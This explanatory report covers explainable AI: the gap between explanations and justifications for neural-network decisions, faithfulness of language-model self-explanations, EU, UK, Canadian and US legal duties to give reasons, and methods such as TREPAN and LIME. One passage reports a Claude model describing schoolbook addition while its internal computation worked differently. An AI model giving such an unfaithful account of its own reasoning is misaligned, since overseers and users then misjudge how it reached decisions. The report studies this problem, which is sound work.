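# Getting justifications from neural networks and presenting them so that people can judge the decision

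## What a justification is and why a neural network does not supply one

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs, without anyone writing out the rules. Banks use neural networks to estimate whether borrowers will repay, and hospitals use them to look for disease in scans. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, recommend decisions in ordinary prose. Often a person then has to accept the output, reject it or defend it to someone else. To do that, they need a justification as well as the output, meaning reasons that show the decision is right under the standard that applies to it. In some fields the law requires such reasons. Research on getting them from neural networks, and presenting them so that people can judge the decision, is part of a field usually called explainable AI, or XAI.

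Suppose a lender uses a neural network to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying and approves anyone who scores above 0.50. High debt and short employment count against an applicant.

| Adverse facts | Estimated chance of repayment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | Approval |
| High debt alone | 0.55 | Approval |
| Short employment alone | 0.60 | Approval |
| Both | 0.20 | Refusal |

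Both facts are true of the applicant in this example, so the score falls below the line and the lender refuses the loan. Either fact alone would have left the score above the line, so it is hard to say which of them was the reason. The applicant, who is the decision subject, wants to know the reason, and a loan officer, who is the reviewer, must decide whether the refusal should stand. The network gives the officer only the score, 0.20.

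### How a network arrives at a score

The application reaches the network as a list of numbers: debt as a share of income, months in the current job, and so on. These numbers go to a layer of small processing units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own, and passes the sum through a fixed function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ,

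h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and f is a simple function with a bend in its graph, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result, h, is the neuron's activation. The activations of the first layer are the inputs to the second, and so on up to a last neuron, which converts its sum to a number between 0 and 1. For this applicant, that number is 0.20.

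Without the bend, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and anyone could see how much each fact had added to it. The bend lets the effect of debt depend on employment, so two facts that are acceptable separately can together lead to a rejection. It also lets networks pick up patterns that a weighted sum would miss, so the lender has a reason to keep it.

The weights start out random, and an algorithm, not a person, adjusts them during training. The developers run past applications through the network, and the algorithm compares each score with what the borrower actually did, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many such corrections, the scores become useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the patterns a network comes to rely on, called its features, emerge from the data during this process and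 are not coded by programmers. In a network for images, early layers may pick out edges and later layers may combine these into faces. The features in a lender's network may not be as easy to describe.

Neither the network's weights nor its activations state the reason for the refusal. The weights are the same for every applicant and contain nothing about this one. The activations are specific to this applicant, but they are unlabelled numbers, and the system may well discard them once it has produced the score. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) contrasts AI systems, which store information about their decisions only if someone designs them to, with doctors, who can normally give the reasons for a diagnosis long after making it. An engineer can have the system record every input, intermediate value and output exactly, but that record would not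 state that the applicant was refused because of the debt. Training adjusted the weights to make the scores more accurate and did not require the network to form or keep a reason.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that an explanation from an AI system need not trace "the flow of bits", just as nobody asks a human official to trace the signals in his own neurons. Legal questions usually concern whether a certain factor affected the outcome, and an investigator can test that from outside, for example by resubmitting a loan application with only the applicant's race changed and seeing whether the decision changes. The argument is fair, and much practical work relies on it. But they also note that somebody must have thought of the factor beforehand and must have data on it. If the lender never recorded age, nobody can identify which of the other inputs are standing in for age. An investigator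 therefore has to reconstruct the reasons for a network's decision, and can do so only in terms of factors that he or she has already thought of.

### Language models and chains of thought

A language model is a network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and then trained further to give useful answers. It writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Many current models also produce a chain of thought, which is text they write while working towards an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this practice with much of the recent progress on hard problems.

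The loan officer can ask such a model for the reasons for its decision and get a fluent paragraph in reply, which the field calls a self-explanation. That paragraph comes from the same kind of weights and activations as the lender's 0.20. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) concedes that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us". The officer now has stated reasons but still has to find out how far to trust them.

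### Explanation and justification

"Why did the lender refuse me?" is ambiguous. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". The first is about causes, such as the physics that makes planets round, and the second is about purposes, such as what the designer of a ball bearing wanted its round shape to do. People who ask about a decision may want either kind of answer, and often want both.

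For Miller, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, normally one that cites causes. A justification "explains why a decision is good", and it need not describe how the decision was actually reached. In the loan case, an explanation would state that the combination of high debt and short employment lowered the network's score to 0.20, and perhaps identify which parts of the network were responsible. A justification would apply the lender's standard, which is to lend only to people who are likely to repay. People with heavy debts and new jobs often fail to repay, and the file accurately records that this applicant has both.

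A decision can have a correct explanation without a sound justification, or the reverse. If the file has confused the applicant with someone of the same name, the explanation is still correct, because the network did respond to those two facts, but the justification fails because they are about someone else. Suppose instead that the facts are right but the network actually responded to the applicant's postcode. The justification may still be a sound argument for refusing, but it doesn't explain the network's decision.

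Writers in the field do not keep to this usage. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, found that some treat "justification" as a synonym for explanation and others make it a sub-theme. The sharpest distinction they report comes from Xie and colleagues, who built a tool to help non-radiologist physicians read chest X-rays. For Xie's team, an explanation is intrinsic to the system, such as how it processes the pixels of the image, whereas a justification adds outside information: how common the diagnosis is, the patient's history, and similar and dissimilar images from other people. The physicians often wanted this outside information. That fits Miller's definition well, and it also shows why even a complete view of a network's internals would not be enough for a reviewer, since the standard for the decision and much of the evidence for it lie outside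 the network.

Miller warns engineers that extracting a chain of causes and displaying it is not the same as explaining it to someone, because most people cannot interpret such a chain, however well it is presented.

### Faithful and plausible reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers had been conflating two properties of explanations. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a system with a separate component that writes the explanations, trained on explanations written by humans. Its explanations will sound like reasons a sensible person would give, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation.

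A faithful account of how a classifier made a decision can show that it decided for a bad reason. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) describes a very accurate classifier for breast-cancer images, a case taken from earlier work by Kaufman and colleagues. The classifier had learned to recognise the resolution of the scanner, and in its data the high-resolution images tended to be the cancerous ones. "This scan shows cancer because it came from a high-resolution machine" would be a true report of what the classifier did, but no doctor would accept it as grounds for a diagnosis. The report is valuable because it reveals this problem, which the accuracy figures did not show.

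A model can also give a valid justification that does not describe how it reached its answer. Anthropic researchers traced the internal activity of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. They found that one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another, working in parallel, determined the last digit, and that together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. That justifies the answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95, but it is a false account of the model's computation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide.

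If the justification for a sum is good, it hardly matters that it misdescribes what the network did, because the reader can check every step. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to harder decisions. It judges language models' self-explanations to be highly plausible but questionably faithful, and proposes that decision-makers treat them as arguments to weigh instead of reports of the model's internal process. But it also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These two positions are compatible only if the reader can check the argument independently. An officer who can verify the debt and the employment record, and who knows the lender's standard, can judge this one refusal on the stated reasons alone, whatever the network did. But if the network actually bases its decisions on postcodes, the officer won't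 learn that from the stated reasons, and will keep approving its refusals as long as debt and employment happen to provide a good enough argument for them.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that plausible but unfaithful reasons may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an account that the judge mistakes for the model's actual reasoning. Miller, by contrast, allows that a convincing account could sometimes matter more than the true cause if the aim is to win a person's trust. That may be acceptable for a film recommendation, but it is hard to see how such an account would help a judge or loan officer, who has to find out whether to trust the model.

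Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot see whether an account is faithful to what the model relied on, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the account. An unfaithful account can still help people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misstated what the model had relied on. Usefulness and faithfulness therefore need separate tests.

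*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that all tests of faithfulness use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, because an account short enough to read leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an account is, and for which inputs. By that looser measure, language models' self-explanations show some faithfulness, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they help others predict what the models will do.

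### Earlier attempts to get reasons from machines

Older AI programs had less of this problem. They worked by logical inference over symbols, and *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes that people could trace their steps. The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists. When MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that required it. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were necessarily faithful, because MYCIN displayed the same rules it was using.

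MYCIN's explanations were often weak justifications. One rule kept the program from recommending tetracycline for young children, and a doctor who asked would see that rule. But the program did not contain the reason for the rule, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's successors, emphasized in the early 1980s that the specialists had supplied their conclusions without the medical knowledge behind them.

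Neural networks lack even explicit rules. During the 1990s researchers tried to supply them through rule extraction, and by 1995 there were enough methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to publish a survey and critique. Some methods worked out which combinations of inputs would push each neuron past its threshold. Others fitted rules to the network's answers without examining its internal workings. Applied to the lender's network, either kind might produce "refuse if debt is high and employment is short", which an officer can read at once. Gilpin and colleagues find that simplified models make nice explanations but do not give a true and complete picture of what the network does, and extracted rules share this weakness.

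Work on explanation slowed after the era of rule-based programs and revived in the 2010s, as networks spread into decisions that people cared about. In 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to develop models that people could understand better and that stayed accurate. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms* records a further aim, to study the "explanation interface" through which the reasons reach the user. The programme also covered the psychology of explanation, and its literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), has a chapter on psychological theories as well as a history of explanation in AI. The programme therefore treated the model, the interface and the user's psychology as parts of one problem, although much of the early work went into the model. *Foundations of Explainable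 Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the programme as largely concerned with methods for interpreting deep networks after the fact.

In the same years, Miller complained that most researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson can use. Some of the programme's teams did focus on users. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by participants in the programme, stresses that the explanations were for users, not developers. Its main study paired people with AI helpers in a small game built on StarCraft II and let them choose when to rely on the helper. It recorded how well they played and what they believed about the helper's strengths and weaknesses. Players improved on both measures when they received explanations, but the team found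 no significant improvement on either when players had the helper without explanations.

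## Deciding what the justification must allow people to judge

Different people need to judge different things about a decision. In the loan case, the officer must decide whether the refusal should stand. The applicant must decide whether to accept it, correct the file or challenge the lender. A court or regulator may have to decide whether the lender acted lawfully, perhaps across thousands of refusals. Anyone seeking reasons from the network must therefore first settle who will judge the decision and by what standard.

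These people can also catch different mistakes. When the lender has confused an applicant with someone of the same name, the applicant will notice if the lender shows them the data it used, whereas the officer has no reason to doubt the file. The officer knows the lending policy, and may see that an applicant's employment history is short only because they have just qualified as a doctor. Neither could discover from one refusal that the network relies on postcodes, but a regulator could, by comparing many decisions or by resubmitting applications with only the postcode changed.

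So the officer needs the lending standard, the facts in the file and where they came from, and some idea of what the score leaves out and how often it is wrong. The applicant needs to know which of their data counted against them, what would have helped and whom to ask for a review. The regulator needs records and access to the system. One text can hardly meet all these needs, and the law in several places now separates them in roughly this way.

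### What European law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets most of the rules on what a decision subject may learn. Its Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to state their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

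A company might try to avoid the rule by having someone else calculate the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about a woman called OQ in the court papers, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it had used or how much each one counted. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges saw that otherwise only the bank would owe OQ an explanation, which it could not give because the agency held the information.

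In February 2025, the judges considered what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had assessed her, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Viennese court handling her case saw clear signs that the agency's account did not match the assessment that had led to the refusal.

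The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person in CK's position can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The judges reasoned that nobody can contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, since most people could not follow either. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, the lender could tell the refused borrower that with lower debt the score would have been 0.60 and it would have approved the loan.

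The explanation must cover what the company "actually applied", so a plausible account is not enough. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the equal weighting it described to CK, it must explain the real one. It is less clear how CK could check this. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted her to receive the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the account against other cases. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's requirements. Under its ruling, CK can see her own data and verify that they are correct. If the company believes that the rest of the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much she may see. A national law cannot exclude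 access to trade secrets as a rule, as Austria's did. The decision subject therefore gets a short account, and an authority that can see more can test whether it is true. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

Lenders that put a person at the end of the process may still avoid Article 22, since the decision is then arguably not "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities have long held that the person's involvement must be more than a token. In the largest test so far, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for suspending or removing drivers automatically over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling them too little about it. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*,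 a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates the national authorities, gives the amount and cites Articles 22 and 13 as the legal grounds. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French authority that first received the drivers' complaint, describes "the complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies ever having automated permanent removals and says 126 drivers in Europe were removed for low ratings in 2021, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

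For consumer loans, a newer law makes the dispute over "solely" matter less. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by involving an officer in the decision. The borrower can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives the implementation date as 20 November 2026, although a directive applies to borrowers only through the laws of each member state.

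Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on the output of a high-risk AI system and that, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that this right does not extend to credit scoring, because Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides an explanation. The right matters more for decisions about jobs, schooling or public benefits. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported. Article 86 is in a different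 chapter from those duties, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

### Standards in Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain has moved away from the EU's prohibition. Rijo explains that since 5 February 2026, UK law has allowed significant automated decisions as long as there are safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. Under the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The article does not specify how much of the reasoning that information must include.

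British public officials also have a duty concerning how they reach decisions. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, about a minister who tried to overrule a council's plans for its schools, the House of Lords considered whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. The courts give officials considerable discretion over how much inquiry is enough. Still, a housing official who accepts a network's recommendation without finding out what it predicts, or what data it lacks, would struggle to meet this test, even if the recommendation was right. The interface therefore has to show the official what is missing as well as what the system found.

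Canadian courts review the reasons for a decision as well as its outcome. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed a decision to cancel the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to undercover Russian spies. The court held that a decision is reasonable if it follows from a coherent chain of reasoning and the facts and the law support it. If a decision-maker was required to give reasons and gave inadequate ones, it is not enough that someone could have justified the outcome, and a court should not normally supply better reasons afterwards. An agency that let a network decide and then had software write a plausible argument for the result would have trouble meeting this standard, because the argument would have played no part in the decision.

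American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal, and "you did not reach the qualifying score" is not specific enough. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them.

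A notice that listed "high debt" and "short employment" would probably satisfy that rule in the loan case. It would not tell the applicant that they would have been approved with only one of these problems, which is the most useful thing for them to know if they want to apply again. A notice that followed the CJEU's suggestion about changes in the data would tell them this. Under *Vavilov*, the lender would instead have to give an argument from its standard to this refusal. Before a team chooses a method for getting reasons out of the network, it has to know whether it must provide a list of factors, a statement of what would have changed the result, or an argument.

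### Reasons that answer "why is this right?"

Most of these laws let people find out how a decision was made. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that this leaves out what decision subjects most want to know. They suggest that people see a scoring system as a kind of hand puppet of the institution behind it, rather than as a disinterested calculator. People therefore judge its output as they would judge the institution's own act, by asking whether it was right. A list of weighted factors can't answer that question, because the answer depends on goals and values that people chose before the system was used on any case, such as what to predict and whom the prediction should serve.

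Their term "justification" covers both local justifications, which concern one person's outcome, and global ones, which defend using the system at all. They propose four principles for designing both. A justification should be normative, setting out the values and intentions that guide the system. It should be argumentative, presenting the views of the different parties. It should be challengeable, so that readers feel free to oppose it. Finally, it should be relational, suited to the relationship between the institution and the person who receives it.

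Kolářová and Schmude apply the principles to a system that Austria's public employment service, AMS, planned to use to rate how employable job-seekers were. Counsellors would have used the ratings when deciding what support to offer. The Austrian authorities halted the system in 2020. One of the two sample justifications gives points for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that AMS said had guided the system's development. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system met those principles in practice.

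That further sheet seems essential. Without it, the list of principles is the institution's account of itself, which a job-seeker cannot test. The samples also would not show a job-seeker whether their own rating was right. A woman with a low rating could learn that AMS valued fairness and recognised the danger of misclassification, and still not know whether the system had her work history right. Global justifications help people judge whether an institution should use such a system, which is a proper subject for public argument, but they cannot replace evidence about the case. Kolářová and Schmude accept part of this point. They hold that institutions, rather than the people affected, should be responsible for making sure decisions are legitimate.

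Górski focuses more on the individual case. He compares the difference between explanation and justification to the distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery and the context of justification. Like Doshi-Velez and colleagues, he points out that people don't ask human decision-makers about their neurons. They expect a judge to give the facts, the applicable law and an argument connecting them. In Górski's view, the standard technical tools give consumers the equivalent of the neurons, such as a report that an age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. Averages over all cases can also mislead, because income may carry half the weight in the model overall even when credit history decided a particular case. In earlier work, he found that lawyers did not know how to interpret text in which such a tool had highlighted the words that influenced a classifier. A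 lender that sends a customer this material formally complies with the law, but Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction".

He thinks the lender should give the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and the steps from these to the refusal. He compares a bank that buys a credit score to a court that consults an expert. A Polish court will usually follow the expert's opinion, but it cannot justify its judgment merely by reporting that the expert decided the matter. The bank should likewise have to explain why the score, together with everything else it knows, supports a refusal.

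The comparison with judges is weaker. A judge who gives a reason is under some pressure to follow it in the next case, and a higher court can hold the judge to it. An argument that a bank employee or a language model composes after the network has decided does not constrain the network, which may treat the next applicant in a way that is inconsistent with the argument. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lender in the EU also has to describe the procedure it actually applied, so a sound argument for the refusal is not sufficient if the network used something else. Applicants are best served by getting both the argument and a description of the procedure, and by being told if the two conflict. If the lender's argument is based on debt but the network's score is based on the postcode, an officer has reason to review the decision.

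### Whether acceptance shows that a ruling was sound

Kolářová and Schmude expect good justifications to make unfavourable decisions easier to accept, at least for people who share the institution's aims. Some recent evidence suggests that explanations do this. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, others received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none. The ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026) gives the averages on seven-point scales.

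| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect. That feeling has value of its own, and someone who loses a case fairly is better off understanding why than fighting on. But the participants only imagined a ruling and had nothing at stake, and the reported figures do not separate sound rulings from unsound ones. The results for appeals suggest that whether the ruling was sound may have mattered little. A general explanation of how the AI works contains no information about whether a particular ruling was correct, yet it reduced the intention to appeal by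 0.80, nearly as much as the 0.93 reduction from an explanation of the recommendation itself.

If explanations discourage all appeals equally, more wrong rulings will stand. Suppose that 10 rulings in every 100 are wrong, that half of all losers appeal, and that they cannot tell which rulings are wrong. Five of the wrong rulings then reach a higher court. If an explanation reduces appeals to 30 in 100 without helping anyone see the errors, only three wrong rulings reach it. A justification that helped people judge would lead those with good grounds to appeal and the others not to. A fall in the number of appeals, or a rise in trust, cannot show whether that has happened. An institution that measures its explanations by how few complaints follow could easily reward the ones that hide its mistakes.

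### Whether a good record can replace reasons

Some philosophers would deny what this report has assumed so far, that people need reasons they can read. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because it did work. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should treat AI the same way and judge it by careful tests of its accuracy. His argument is supported by a more general view, reliabilism. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, roughly, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. On this view, a long record of correct predictions would itself give the lender a good reason to follow the score. It may be a better reason than a readable argument, since people can find an argument convincing when it is wrong. An officer who rejects a score because the reasons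 seem weak might replace a system that errs once in a hundred cases with a human judgment that errs far more often. Human officials may also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions.

In 1993 the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon made up a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital, and trained neural networks to decide who qualified. An applicant had to meet six conditions. They had to be of pension age (60 for women and 65 for men), have paid four of the last five contributions, be the patient's spouse, not be absent from the UK, and have no more than £3,000 in capital. They also had to live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient was staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient was an out-patient. Each case contained 64 facts, 52 of them irrelevant.

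The networks got about 99% of new cases right. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and had the same success. They then built test cases that all met every condition except the one about distance, which only some met, so a network could answer correctly only if it had learned that condition. The networks scored about 50% on these cases, the same as if they had approved everybody. They scored between 50% and 53% on a similar test of the age condition.

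The network could be highly accurate without having learned the rule because of how the cases were distributed. Half the applicants in the ordinary data were eligible. The others failed 4.1 of the six conditions on average, so a network that missed one reason for refusing them would usually have another. A system that ignored two of the conditions could still classify 98.95% of the cases correctly. It would approve everyone who was eligible, so all its errors would be approvals of ineligible people, about 2% of that group. These errors would include every applicant whose only failed condition was one of the two ignored, so the system's 99% accuracy is no evidence that its decision about such an applicant is correct.

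More data helped only a little. When Steging and colleagues increased the training set from 2,400 cases to 50,000, ordinary accuracy rose to 99.8%, but the networks scored only 64% to 67% on the distance test. Changing the training data so that each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition helped much more. With 50,000 such cases, a network with one hidden layer scored about 97% on the distance test and 98.5% on the age test.

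They found a similar fault with a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they have caused. Networks trained on 500 cases reached 98% to 99% accuracy overall. One requirement is that the wrongful act must be attributable to the person. In test cases that met every requirement except this one, the networks with three hidden layers wrongly imposed a duty to pay 87.5% of the time.

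The experiments used small networks and artificial cases, so they cannot show how often a large modern model misses part of a rule. They do show that a network can miss part of a rule and still be highly accurate. A defender of reliability can fairly reply that Steging and colleagues found the fault through further tests, not by reading the networks' reasons, so the remedy was more thorough testing. That seems right, and it improves the reliability view by adding that the test record should cover each condition separately, including cases in which only that condition decides the outcome.

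The reply still faces two difficulties. First, someone must already know the rule to write such tests. An authority knows the rule for a benefit that a statute defines, but a lender that wants to predict repayment has no list of conditions to test. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its record covers mostly the applicants it approved. Second, a record concerns many cases, while an applicant is contesting one. The lender may be right about 99 applicants in 100, but this applicant cannot tell from that whether the debt in the file is theirs. Górski notes that American courts could accept the secrecy of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, because there was a separate rationale for the decision. A good record can justify relying on a network as one source of evidence, particularly where the aim is a correct prediction and somebody later checks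 the outcomes. The lender must still show that its facts are right and that it applied the standard it claims to apply.

### From a standard to the required information

A team can use the following table before choosing an explanation method. Several standards usually apply to the same decision, and each adds its own information.

| Standard | Information that people need to judge by it |
|---|---|
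| The facts must be accurate | The personal data that the system used, their source and date, and a way to correct them |
| The decision must follow a stated rule | The rule, the finding and evidence on each condition, and test results for cases that turn on one condition alone |
| The prediction must be reliable | Recent error rates for similar cases, with wrong refusals and wrong approvals shown separately, and the groups whose outcomes nobody knows |
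| The person must be able to contest the decision | The factors that the system actually applied, the changes that would have altered the result, and the name and powers of whoever can reverse it |
| The reviewer must have made a proper inquiry | What the score predicts, what information is missing, what the reviewer checked, and the reviewer's own reasons |
| A court or regulator must be able to test the account | The inputs, score, threshold and version of the system, how often reviewers depart from the score, and any secret material that the authority asks to see |
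| The institution must be entitled to use the system | Its purpose, the people who chose that purpose, the arguments against it, and evidence on whether the stated principles hold in practice |

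## Extracting reasons from how inputs change the output

Under several of these standards, the lender has to know which facts its network used. One way to find out without looking inside the network is to change the application and record the new score. The table of four scores for the refused borrower shows the results for two facts. With 20 facts that could each be present or absent, a complete table would have more than a million rows. Researchers have therefore developed methods that try only some of the changes and summarise the results as a tree, a rule or a number for each fact.

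### Trees that imitate the network

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that imitates a whole network with a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether debt is high, that leads each case to a decision. Ordinary algorithms grow such trees from past cases and run short of them in the lower branches. TREPAN can invent as many cases as it needs, because the network will classify every one of them. It works as follows:

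1. It labels each training case with the network's decision, whatever the true outcome was.
2. It chooses which branch to extend by multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. It invents further cases that would reach this branch, drawing each input at random from its distribution in the training data, and gets the network's decision on them. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 real and invented cases before choosing a test.
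4. It adds the test that best separates the decisions. A test can ask for a minimum number of conditions, such as at least two out of three.
5. It stops extending a branch when nearly all the cases there get the same decision, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

For the lender's network, a tree with a single test, whether both adverse facts are true, matches all four rows of the table.

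Real networks are harder for a tree to match. Craven and Shavlik measured each tree's fidelity, the percentage of new cases on which it agreed with the network. They also compared its accuracy with the network's and with that of a tree that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
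| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees disagreed with the networks on between 4% and 14% of cases. If the tree would approve a borrower whom the network refused, it can't explain the refusal. Even when the tree and the network agree, the tree may reach the decision on other grounds. A tree could miss a condition that rarely decides a case and still have high fidelity, just as the welfare networks of Steging's team missed conditions and still had high accuracy.

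*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents a descendant of TREPAN that calculates how many examples and tests the tree needs for a statistical guarantee of agreement with the network's outputs. The guarantee does not cover the network's reasons for those outputs. The paper uses the method to study gender bias in BERT-family language models.

### A simple model around one decision

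A reviewer usually has one case to decide, and a tree for the whole network may be least accurate exactly there. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that imitates the network only in the neighbourhood of a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case by removing randomly chosen parts, such as words from a text or patches from an image. It records the network's score for each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple model to the results. That model is the surrogate, and LIME chooses the one that minimises

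L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here x is the case, f is the network, g is the surrogate, and z is an altered copy of x, which g receives as a list z′ of the parts still present. L adds up the squared differences between the two models' scores, each weighted by πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). This weight shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and the width σ sets how fast. Ω(g) penalises complexity in the surrogate. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues made g a weighted sum of at most K parts so that a person could read it.

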